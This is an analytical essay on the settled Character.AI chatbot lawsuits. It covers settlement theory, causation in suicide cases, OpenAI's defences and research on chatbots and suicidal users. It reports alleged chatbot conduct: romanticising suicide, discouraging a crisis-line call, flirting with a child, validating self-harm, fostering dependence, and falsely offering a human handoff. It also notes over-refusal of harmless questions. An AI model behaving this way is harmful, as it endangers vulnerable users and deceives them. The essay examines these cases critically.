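The timing of an earlier change is evidence that the lawsuits influenced the company. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced measures to block sexual conversations with minors on the day Garcia sued in October 2024. It must have prepared them beforehand, but the choice of day suggests that it wanted something to announce when the complaint became public. The improvements were limited. Soon after the suit, reporters at Futurism found many characters that romanticised suicide. One of them discouraged a reporter from contacting a real crisis line, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI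 and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. She describes the company's approach to safety as "deeply reactive".

It is harder to say what prompted the 2025 ban. If the main cause was fear of paying damages, the company had a strong reason to act in May, when Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, but it waited another five months. Much happened towards the end of that period:

- In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into seven companies' chatbots. Garcia and A.F. testified to the Senate, and three more families sued.
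- In October, the Bureau reported on a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It had logged more than 3,000 conversations and kept flirting with a reporter who said she was a child.
- In the week of the ban, senators introduced a bill to prohibit AI companions for minors.

In its explanation, which SiliconANGLE quotes, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators but not the lawsuits. A defendant has good reason to leave lawsuits out, because the plaintiffs could use the statement against it. But the concern the company described was close to the families' concern. It said people had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", which is a question about the product's design rather than any particular message.

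Outside observers gave different explanations for Character.AI's ban on children talking to its chatbots. The Tech Justice Law Project pointed to its own suit, the cases that followed and investigations by state attorneys general, while Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) cited lawmakers as well as lawsuits. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, the tech trade group that had sided with the defendants over Google's liability, presented the ban as voluntary self-regulation, like age ratings for films and video games. But she thought other companies might follow because of government investigations and the public outcry that the litigation had generated.

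These pressures were connected. Garcia's lawsuit made her a national figure before she testified to the Senate, and journalists tested the service more closely after she sued. Steve Padilla, a California state senator, worked with her on a law that lets families sue the operators of unsafe chatbots. "None of that would have been possible without her fierce advocacy and strength," he said in a statement that Tiku quotes. The lawsuits therefore probably changed Character.AI's conduct mainly by drawing the attention of regulators and the press. The evidence that the company acted to avoid paying damages is weaker.

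### The comparison with tobacco

Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counts the Character.AI settlement among the signs that chatbot makers may face what cigarette makers faced in the 1990s, when almost every US state sued the tobacco industry. The settlements cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars and changed how it could sell cigarettes.

Individual smokers had been suing since the 1950s, but for four decades they almost never won any money. The companies fought every case, and juries tended to blame smokers for choosing to smoke. Internal documents that came out in the 1990s showed that the companies had long known that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused disease. The states also sued to recover the public money they had spent treating sick smokers, which made it much harder for the companies to argue that the plaintiff had chosen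 to smoke. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They also accepted limits on advertising, agreed not to target young people and put millions of pages of internal documents online. To cover the payments, they raised cigarette prices, which reduced smoking further.

A closer modern parallel is the settlement that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reached with a coalition of state attorneys general in August 2026, days into a trial. According to Hendrix's *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (2026), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to about $17 billion, of which about $5 billion depends on whether its rivals accept similar obligations. A separate agreement with Texas brings the potential total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

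| | Tobacco, 1998 | Meta, August 2026 | Character.AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued | 46 states | State attorneys general | Families in four states |
| Payment | About $206 billion over 25 years | Up to about $18 billion, with Texas | Confidential |
| Required changes | Advertising limits, no targeting of young people | Time limits, night-time blocks, age checks, an independent auditor | None disclosed |
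| Internal evidence | Millions of pages published | Some emerged at the trial | None disclosed under the settlement |

In Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026), James Steyer, who heads the child advocacy group, called the Meta deal "social media's Big Tobacco moment". He attributed it partly to evidence from the trial and partly to a bill pending in California. Others thought even this deal did not justify the comparison. Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, told Hendrix that tobacco "wasn't actually a moment, it was a movement", and placed the Meta settlement nearer the beginning of the story. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, called the deal a "Trojan horse" because it moved towards industry self-regulation and, on his early reading, did not require Meta to disclose data about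 harm.

These criticisms apply more strongly to Character.AI, whose settlement came without a public payment, any disclosed duty to change the product or an outside auditor. The families got a result far sooner than the early smokers, who mostly got nothing, but their cases will never produce the evidence that a trial could have brought out. *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasts the two companies with social media firms that were preparing to fight in court. Later that month, plaintiffs' lawyers Lexi Hazam and Previn Warren called the settlements by Snap and TikTok in a social media case an "important step" but looked to the coming trials to bring out more evidence (Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial*).

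An early settlement can still help plaintiffs in cases against other companies if the settling company agrees to cooperate. Liggett, a small cigarette maker, settled with more than 20 states in 1997, before its larger competitors. It publicly acknowledged that smoking is addictive and handed over internal documents that helped the states pursue the rest of the industry. The parties to the Character.AI settlement have not announced any agreement to share evidence.

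State governments, which were decisive against tobacco, had no part in the January settlement, but they have since begun suing chatbot makers. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, making many of the same claims states had brought against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

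## The view that settling left the main legal questions unanswered

The families' early settlement deprived other families, chatbot makers and judges of evidence and rulings that a trial and an appeal could have produced. A month after the parties announced the deal, Calvert wrote that chatbot lawsuits raise "critical questions that settlements won't resolve". He named three: whether a chatbot is a product or a service, whether it caused a particular death, and whether the First Amendment protects its output. He thought the last might matter most. If the amendment protects the output, he argued, most injury claims will probably fail unless the plaintiff meets the Supreme Court's demanding test for unlawful incitement.

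Goldman reportedly agreed. An online article, *Google & Character.AI Settle AI Harm Lawsuits*, quotes him as saying the deal "could prevent clear rulings" on AI companies' liability for their models' output. The article gives no source for the quotation and misdates Character.AI's ban on under-18s by a year, so it is weak evidence of his exact words. The point does fit his criticism of Conway's order.

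Calvert and Goldman both think chatbot output is speech, so they had reason to hope a higher court would correct Conway. People on the plaintiffs' side have more often looked to trials for evidence, as Hazam and Warren did in the social media litigation.

### What a trial and an appeal could have supplied

At a trial, Garcia's lawyers could have questioned people from Character.AI and Google under oath and in public. They could have asked, for example, what Character.AI knew about teenagers' attachment to its characters and whether managers had rejected proposals for an age check. Internal emails and test results might have contained the answers. Lawyers usually receive such documents during discovery, often under an order that keeps them confidential, and the public sees them only when someone files them in court or shows them to a jury. The settlement removed the main opportunity to make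 them public.

A jury would also have had to decide whether the app was defective and whether the defect caused Setzer's death. Rinkerman (2026) points out in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* that Conway had only assumed the alleged facts were true. He adds that her order has nevertheless become prominent in the debate, partly through its "dramatic recitation of the alleged facts". The defendants therefore never had a chance to contest the best-known account of the case before a jury.

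If Garcia had won, the jury would have set a dollar amount for the harm. One award only roughly predicts the next, but insurers and chatbot makers would have had a public number to start from.

An appeal would have gone to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Its ruling on the First Amendment would have bound every federal trial judge in those states. Whether an app is a product is a question of state law, so the court could have asked the Florida Supreme Court to answer it. FIRE had wanted a higher court to step in immediately. It argued that if AI output is not speech, plaintiffs could win damages for the spread of ideas in ways courts have refused to allow for other media.

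None of this was certain. If the jury had decided that the app did not cause the death, an appeals court might not have needed to decide whether the app was a product. The parties could also have settled during the trial or the appeal. But the January deal covered the other families' suits too, so none of them could replace Garcia's. In Montoya, the parties asked the judge to cancel every deadline, according to a court filing that Rinkerman quotes.

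### Fiss's argument against settlement

*Against Settlement*, by Yale law professor Fiss (1984), makes the classic argument that settlements can harm the public. He wrote it when US courts were adopting rules to encourage parties to settle. Fiss argued that supporters of these rules saw any agreement as a success because they wrongly pictured many lawsuits as quarrels between two neighbours.

One objection to settlement is that the parties may have unequal power. A poorer plaintiff may lack the information to predict how a trial would end, may need money quickly, or may be unable to pay for a long case. The defendant can work out what a trial would cost the plaintiff and lower its offer by that amount. A.F.'s account of forced arbitration and threatened appeals fits this description. Fiss acknowledged that a defendant who seems rich may be just as anxious to settle, but he thought this was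 rare. Character Technologies, which filed for bankruptcy nine months after the deal, may have been such a defendant, but Google was not.

Fiss also doubted that the people who agree to a settlement can always speak for everyone it binds. In a class action, a judge must approve the deal because most members of the class are absent. Fiss objected that the judge can only compare the deal with the judgment a trial might have produced, and that by then both sides want it approved. Settlements for injured children have the same weakness, and whoever reviewed the sums in the Character.AI deal had no jury award in a similar case to compare them with.

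Some disputes also require a judge to supervise the defendant for years, and Fiss argued that a judge who never heard the evidence would struggle to do this well. His objection matters less for the Character.AI cases, because the parties have disclosed no continuing duty for a court to supervise.

The part of Fiss's argument most relevant to Garcia's case is that judges are public officials whose job is to interpret the law and give it force, as well as to end quarrels. Judges cannot go looking for cases, so when the parties settle, a judge loses the chance to say what the law is, and "society gets less than what appears". Fiss did not want judges to force anyone to trial, but he thought that settlement "should be neither encouraged nor praised". He worried about cases with "a genuine social need for an authoritative interpretation of law", among others. Garcia's case fits that description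 because judges elsewhere had little to consult besides Conway's order.

Marc Galanter and Mia Cahill answered ten years later, in *Most Cases Settle* (1994), that neither settlement nor judgment is good or bad in itself. The quality of both varies, so they asked which settlements work well and how courts could improve them. On this approach, the Character.AI deal should be compared with the trial these families would probably have had, with its delays, expense and uncertain result. Some settlements also come after a ruling. Conway had written a detailed opinion before the parties settled, and lawyers still discuss it.

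In *Comments on Owen M. Fiss, Against Settlement (1984)*, Jack Weinstein (2009), a federal judge known for handling mass-injury litigation, made the more practical objection that trying every such case would overwhelm the courts. This is a weak argument against trying one of five Character.AI suits, but a much stronger one in the social media litigation, where thousands of cases are pending.

Fiss was right that the public can lose something when a case like Garcia's settles, but that does not mean Garcia should have kept litigating. She and her family would have borne most of the burden of getting a clear ruling that would have benefited everyone.

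### The families' reasons for settling

The Social Media Victims Law Center declined to comment to K-12 Dive on the settlement, so outsiders can only infer why the families agreed to it. Privacy is a likely reason. In a trial about a child's mental health, the defence looks for other causes in the child's medical records, friendships and home. OpenAI has already done this in its answer to a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. According to Calvert, the company disputes what caused his death and cites problems he had before he used ChatGPT.

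The social media cases show how personal the disputed evidence can be. In September 2026, the companies and a group of teenage plaintiffs argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, as reported in Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Several of the children in the Character.AI cases are alive, and the court papers identify some of them only by initials. A trial could have exposed their private lives to the press even if they had won.

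The families could also have lost. A jury might have blamed something else in the child's life, or an appeal court might have accepted the First Amendment defence and thrown out a verdict in their favour. A binding appeal ruling for the defendants would have been worse for other plaintiffs than no ruling.

### The first social media addiction trial

Miller had contrasted Character.AI and Google with social media companies that were preparing to fight in court. Thousands of plaintiffs have accused Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap of designing their apps to addict children, and the first California case was due for trial in Los Angeles in late January 2026. The contrast narrowed when Snap settled a week before the trial and TikTok just before jury selection, both on undisclosed terms. Meta and YouTube went to trial. Google, which owns YouTube, had settled over Character.AI's chatbots that same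 month, so it was evidently deciding case by case.

The case was a bellwether trial, an early trial that both sides use to gauge how juries would treat a large group of similar cases. The plaintiff, known as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her depression and suicidal thoughts. According to the Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026), she blamed the companies' deliberate design choices, which was a way around both Section 230 and the First Amendment.

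*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that jurors heard arguments and evidence for about a month. K.G.M. testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers concentrated on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Because of Section 230, jurors were instructed to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, also testified. Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media, and that she had averaged about a minute a day on its short-video feed.

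On 25 March, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies liable. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. It put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube. Ten of the 12 jurors sided with her on every question, one more than she needed, according to Good Morning America. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case the state brought.

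On the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jurors found that the company had been negligent in designing or operating the service and had failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. They also found that each failure was a "substantial factor" in causing harm. Under that test, a plaintiff can win even if other things in her life contributed, which would help a family in a suicide case. But none of the seven questions contains the word "product" or "defect", so the trial did not settle whether an app can be a defective product under strict liability, the question Conway had considered.

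In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026) or to order a new trial (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). By mid-July, Meta and Google were both appealing (Talk 650 KSTE, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). K.G.M. had won in court but did not yet have the certainty that the Character.AI families got from settling.

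### What the verdict changed

Snap's and TikTok's settlements gave other plaintiffs almost nothing they could use. The amounts were secret, and K.G.M.'s lawyer said TikTok remained a defendant in the other personal injury cases. The trial gave those plaintiffs the executives' public testimony, a figure for damages, and proof that a jury could blame an app's design for a young person's mental illness. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Huamani and Ortutay that a verdict like this "opens the floodgates for so many more".

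The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) overstates the verdicts' legal effect. A jury's verdict sets no precedent, and the Los Angeles verdict did not change the protection that Section 230 gives to posts.

The verdict may have made Meta and YouTube more willing to settle. In May, YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled the first school district case due for trial in federal court, leaving Meta to face the jury alone (The Next Web, *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Meta then settled too. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) accused the companies of "running away" from a test case that they had chosen to try first. Snap and TikTok had already settled on the eve of trial in January, before any verdict, but Meta and YouTube had fought K.G.M.'s case and lost.

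Meta's settlement with the states in August is harder to attribute to the Los Angeles jury's verdict. Meta agreed terms with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia less than ten days after California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took it to trial in Oakland (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). By then it had other reasons to settle. Meta had told the court that the states' demands would come to more than $1.4 trillion. On 10 August, three federal appeal judges had unanimously rejected its argument that Section 230 made it immune from the suits, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). The two sides had also been negotiating for more than two years, starting long before the K.G.M. verdict.

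PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports this last detail and explains that the court entered the deal as a consent judgment. A consent judgment is a settlement that a judge turns into a court order, so a company that breaks it can be held in contempt of court. Fiss had doubts about such orders, because judges hesitate to punish a defendant for breaching what they see as a bargain between the parties. But Meta's order still gives the public far more than the Character.AI families' private contract, since anyone can read Meta's obligations and a judge can enforce them. Gioino's *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (2026) reports that the terms also put pressure on TikTok and YouTube, because part of Meta's payment depends on what they do.

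Galanter and Cahill's point that settlements vary in quality applies here. The states settled with Meta after they had begun to present their case in public, and they obtained published changes to the product. The Character.AI families settled before a trial and have disclosed no such changes, though as private plaintiffs they had much less power to demand them. Courts could still answer the legal questions in other cases, since the Meta settlement does not directly affect the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

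### A ruling against the school districts

In November 2026, a California appeal court ruled on the kind of legal question that a settlement leaves unanswered, and it sided with the companies. Four school districts, in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, had sued Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok over children's mental health. The court refused to revive their claims, agreeing with the trial court that the districts could not sue for negligence or nuisance (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

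School districts sue over the burden on schools rather than an injury to a child, so the ruling doesn't indicate how K.G.M.'s appeal will end. But it shows the risk of asking a higher court to settle the law. The school district in the first federal test case settled in May, while these four districts got a ruling that defendants can use in other cases. Garcia might also have lost if her case had reached an appeals court.

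### Where the comparison with social media breaks down

A social media feed mostly shows posts by other users, but Character.AI's own model writes what its characters say. This helps chatbot plaintiffs in one way, by weakening a Section 230 defence.

In another way it makes their task harder. The K.G.M. jurors could set the posts aside because autoplay and endless scrolling work the same way whatever the posts contain. A jury in Garcia's case could have judged only some of the alleged defects, such as the missing age check, without considering what the chatbot said. The First Amendment defence would therefore have been much more central to her trial than to K.G.M.'s, so K.G.M.'s victory is weak evidence that Garcia would have won.

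The evidence of causation would also have been different. Years of scrolling are hard to reconstruct, but a chatbot company may hold a record of every message its model sent to a child. Such a record could help either side. Lawyers for Adam Raine's family cite messages in which ChatGPT allegedly validated his most self-destructive thoughts, while OpenAI says the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines or people he trusted.

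A bellwether trial is also most useful when many similar cases are waiting, and the Character.AI deal covered only five public suits. A verdict for Garcia would mainly have influenced cases against other companies. By February 2026, Calvert had listed nine suits against OpenAI, and after the settlement it was up to plaintiffs like these to bring a chatbot maker before a jury.

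## The view that the settlement says little about whether the companies were liable

Companies often pay to end lawsuits they expect to win. A trial costs millions of dollars, exposes executives and their emails to press coverage, and leaves the result to a jury. Defence lawyers therefore treat a settlement as a business decision, and on that view the January deal is poor evidence that Character Technologies or Google did anything wrong.

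The history of Garcia's case fits this explanation. After Conway refused an early appeal, a company confident of winning on the First Amendment might still have decided that reaching a higher court would cost too much.

The law was also uncertain. A month before the deal, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), from the corporate law firm McGuireWoods, described the recent wave of chatbot suits as presenting "untested theories" of product liability. A defendant who cannot predict how a court will rule has a reason to settle, whether or not those theories turn out to be sound.

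### What a payment can reveal

An outsider can learn little from a settlement payment. Suppose, using invented figures, that a family has a 20% chance of winning a $50 million verdict. Taking the case through trial would cost the family $3 million and the company $8 million.

On average, the trial would bring the family $10 million (a 20% chance of $50 million), or $7 million after its costs, so the family does better by accepting any offer above $7 million. The company would lose $10 million on average and spend $8 million on its defence, so it does better by settling for anything below $18 million. If the family's chance of winning is only 10%, both limits fall by $5 million.

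| Chance of a $50 million verdict | Average result at trial | Least the family should accept | Most the company should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 million | $7 million | $18 million |
| 10% | $5 million | $2 million | $13 million |

A payment of $10 million falls within both ranges, and it suits both sides whenever the family's chance of winning is between 4% and 26%. If that chance is *p*, the family gains from taking $10 million when 50*p* − 3 is no more than 10, and the company gains from paying it when 50*p* + 8 is at least 10. So even if the parties had published the sum, nobody could have used it to tell a fairly strong claim from a very weak one.

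A very large or very small settlement would be more informative. With the same costs and possible verdict, a company would pay $40 million only if it thought the family had at least a 64% chance of winning, and a family would accept $1 million only if it thought its chance was 8% or less. The Character.AI payments are confidential, so outsiders cannot rule out either extreme.

The example also assumes that the two sides agree on the family's chance of winning. If the family thinks it is 50% and the company thinks it is 10%, the family will want at least $22 million and the company will offer no more than $13 million, so they go to trial. With these figures, a deal is possible only if the family's estimate is no more than 22 percentage points above the company's. The Character.AI settlement therefore suggests that the two sides' estimates were fairly close, but both could have been near 10%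 or near 60%.

Sceptics can push this argument too far, because the settlement is some evidence that the defendants did not think the claims were hopeless. A family with no chance of winning would lose $3 million by going to trial, and a company that knew this would have little reason to pay more than a token sum. But Conway had already refused to dismiss most of the claims, so this evidence adds little to what the public knew.

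### The effect of other lawsuits

A company facing several similar lawsuits also has to consider how losing one would affect the others. Suppose again that the family has a 10% chance of winning, but that losing would cost the company a further $60 million because other families would demand more and new ones would sue. That adds $6 million (10% of $60 million) to the most the company should be willing to pay, raising it from $13 million to $19 million. The family's minimum is still $2 million. The company might then pay $15 million to settle a claim that, on its own, would justify no more than $13 million.

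The prospect of later claims can also be a reason not to settle. Winning a trial might discourage them, and a company known to pay generously may attract more, which is one reason to keep settlement amounts secret.

Character Technologies and Google dealt with the problem by settling all the public suits together. OpenAI faces more cases. By December 2025, a judge was considering whether to coordinate several product liability suits over ChatGPT in California, according to *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026). After the court coordinated them, OpenAI wrote that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file a number of new cases. If OpenAI settles one of these suits, even a large payment may mostly reflect the other cases pending or expected.

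### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

Causation is the hardest part of these claims, and it would probably have been central to the defence if Garcia's case had gone to trial.

A plaintiff has to prove cause in fact, which usually means that the death would not have happened but for the defect. The jury must compare what happened with what would probably have happened if the company had sold a safer version of the same app. On the missing age check, for instance, Garcia would have needed to show that a working check would have kept her son off Character.AI, that he would not have bypassed it or found a similar service, and that he would probably have lived. She might have had a stronger causation argument about the lack of a feature that ended a conversation and alerted a parent when a child mentioned suicide.

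The "substantial factor" test from the K.G.M. trial does not remove this problem. Under California's standard jury instructions, conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

The plaintiff also has to show that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable company would have expected this general kind of injury. The company need not have foreseen what would happen to a particular user. In some chatbot cases, however, it may have had warnings about the person who died. According to Fortune (2025), Adam Raine's parents allege in their complaint against OpenAI that he mentioned suicide 213 times, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that the company's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content.

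If those numbers are right, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger. The automatic flags show that the company could have designed ChatGPT to respond differently as flags accumulated, even if no employee knew about Raine. The numbers are much weaker evidence that a different response would have saved him.

### When suicide breaks the chain of causation

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation between the defendant's wrong and the death. In Scheffer v. Railroad Company (1881), the US Supreme Court refused to hold a railway liable for the suicide of a passenger who had been hurt in a collision about eight months earlier. The court considered his own act the proximate cause of his death.

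Judges have since made exceptions, which vary from state to state:

- **Custody or professional care.** A jail, hospital or doctor may have a duty to protect a person from suicide. In Chirillo v. Granicz (2016), the Florida Supreme Court let a widower pursue a negligence claim against his wife's doctor and left it to a jury to decide whether her suicide was foreseeable.
- **A mental state that the defendant caused.** In Tate v. Canonica (1960), a California appeal court said that a negligent defendant could be liable if the injury left the person unable to control the impulse to die.
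- **Intentional harm.** The same court was readier to hold a defendant liable for a suicide if the defendant had meant to cause serious mental distress.

The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died in 2025 at age 23, make allegations against OpenAI that correspond to all of these exceptions. According to McGuireWoods' summary of their complaint, they allege that ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed therapist, that it encouraged him to withdraw from other people until he became dependent on it and severely depressed, and that OpenAI deliberately aided or encouraged his suicide through the system's design. They also allege that ChatGPT showed him a message about handing the conversation to a human when no human was there.

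OpenAI can challenge each of these allegations. It does not have custody of its users, and it can cite Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), in which the California Supreme Court ruled that pastors who had counselled a suicidal man had no legal duty to refer him to professional help. The plaintiffs can answer that the pastors were not selling a product, and that OpenAI allegedly made their son worse as well as failing to help him. To prove that ChatGPT caused the depression, they will need medical evidence about when it began. The claim of deliberate encouragement may be the hardest to prove, because the plaintiffs must show what people at OpenAI intended, and a chatbot's messages are only indirect evidence of that.

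Setzer's age would have helped Garcia, his mother, because jurors may struggle to see a 14-year-old's suicide as a free and informed choice. Conway had let her negligence claim proceed, but Garcia would still have had to prove causation. The K.G.M. verdict would not have helped her much on that point, because K.G.M. survived and the jury did not have to consider whether a suicide broke the chain of causation.

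### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

OpenAI gave the fullest public version of the causation defence in November 2025, in its answer to the Raines' suit in San Francisco. The company called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*, the company also questioned whether anyone could attribute the death to a "cause" at all.

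In its answer to the family's lawsuit, quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI argues that the harm was caused at least partly by Raine's "unauthorised", "unintended" and "unforeseeable" use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's rules forbid using the chatbot for self-harm, and its terms limit the company's liability. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was accusing the boy of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

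Edelson has the stronger argument. A manufacturer generally has to guard against foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI had built a system to detect conversations about self-harm. Even if a jury found Raine partly at fault, California law would normally reduce the damages rather than defeat the claim.

The argument about prior risk is much stronger. OpenAI says Raine told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. If so, a jury could conclude that he might have died even without ChatGPT. But the law does not excuse a defendant merely because the victim was already vulnerable, and the parents can point out that their son had lived with these thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. They allege that his conversations began with everyday matters such as homework and only later turned to his mental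 health. The jury would have to decide whether he would have survived those last months without ChatGPT.

OpenAI also relies on its count of more than 100 referrals to help, and *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports its claim that the teenager tried to get round the safeguards. His parents reply that the warnings were easy to bypass, and allege that ChatGPT often discussed suicide without offering any crisis resources. Besides the number of referrals, a jury would need to know what ChatGPT wrote between them and whether it gave harmful answers after telling him to seek help.

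Each side says the other leaves out context. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. Both sides evidently think the fuller record helps them. In the Character.AI cases, the companies never had to tell a jury which messages the families had left out.

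### Harm to other people and the duty to warn

OpenAI makes related arguments in lawsuits over shootings, where the person who died was not the user. In April 2025 a gunman killed two men at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that the accused gunman talked with ChatGPT for months and that it helped him plan the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*.

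In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, it sought the dismissal of three suits over the attack, arguing that a chatbot maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A spokesperson had earlier said that ChatGPT gave facts available from public sources and did not encourage harm.

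Joshi's complaint addresses both foreseeability and causation. She argues that "any thinking human" would have recognised the threat from the conversations (Waagmeester, 2026, *Alleged FSU shooter was ‘co-conspiring’ with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges*) and that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was a "substantial factor" in the harm (quoted in CyberScoop). In her later response to OpenAI, she argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

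The "thinking human" argument is incomplete because, although a person reading the messages might have seen the danger, nobody at OpenAI reads most conversations. A court would first have to decide whether the company should have been monitoring them. Rinkerman considers it a core unsettled issue in chatbot litigation whether, and how far, a provider must identify users who are likely to misuse its system. OpenAI's point about public facts also has a weakness, because a chatbot can select and combine facts to suit one person's stated aims, which a library book cannot do.

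The company's knowledge is easier to show in the suits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where the attacker killed eight people. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's account in June 2025 after conversations about gun violence. Employees discussed telling the police but decided against it.

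OpenAI denies that it had a duty to do so, and told the court that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)). Since Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), therapists in California have had to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

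The plaintiffs allege negligence and aiding and abetting. They say updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made it easier for the shooter to get violent content. OpenAI replies that the shooter disliked the new version, spoke of moving to other AI tools, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. If that is true, it weakens the claim that the updates caused the attack, but not the separate complaint that OpenAI should have called the police in June.

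A ruling for OpenAI in the shooting cases would not necessarily protect a chatbot maker from a suit like Garcia's. She alleged that Character Technologies' product had harmed the child who was using it, not that the company had failed to warn the police about a dangerous stranger. A company's duty to its users is much better established than its duty to people those users may injure.

### Research on chatbots and suicidal users

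Most studies test how chatbots respond to suicidal messages, because researchers can do this without putting anyone at risk. In a 2025 study, Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues asked clinicians to rate how risky 30 questions about suicide were. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, which produced 9,000 answers.

Fortune (2025) reported that McBain was "relatively pleasantly surprised" that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all regularly refused to answer the six highest-risk questions. They differed more on questions at the next risk level down, which ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. A plaintiff could use that gap as evidence that a more cautious design was feasible, but a defendant could reply that Gemini's caution also led it to refuse harmless requests for basic statistics.

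A study by Pichowicz and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, tested something closer to a real conversation. They sent 29 chatbots a scripted series of messages in which the user's suicide risk gradually increased. None of the chatbots met the researchers' full criteria for an adequate response, though 15 met a looser standard. But the script was far shorter than the months of conversation in the lawsuits.

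Studies of real users have other limits. In a 2025 experiment, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot most each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The experiment also did not measure suicide.

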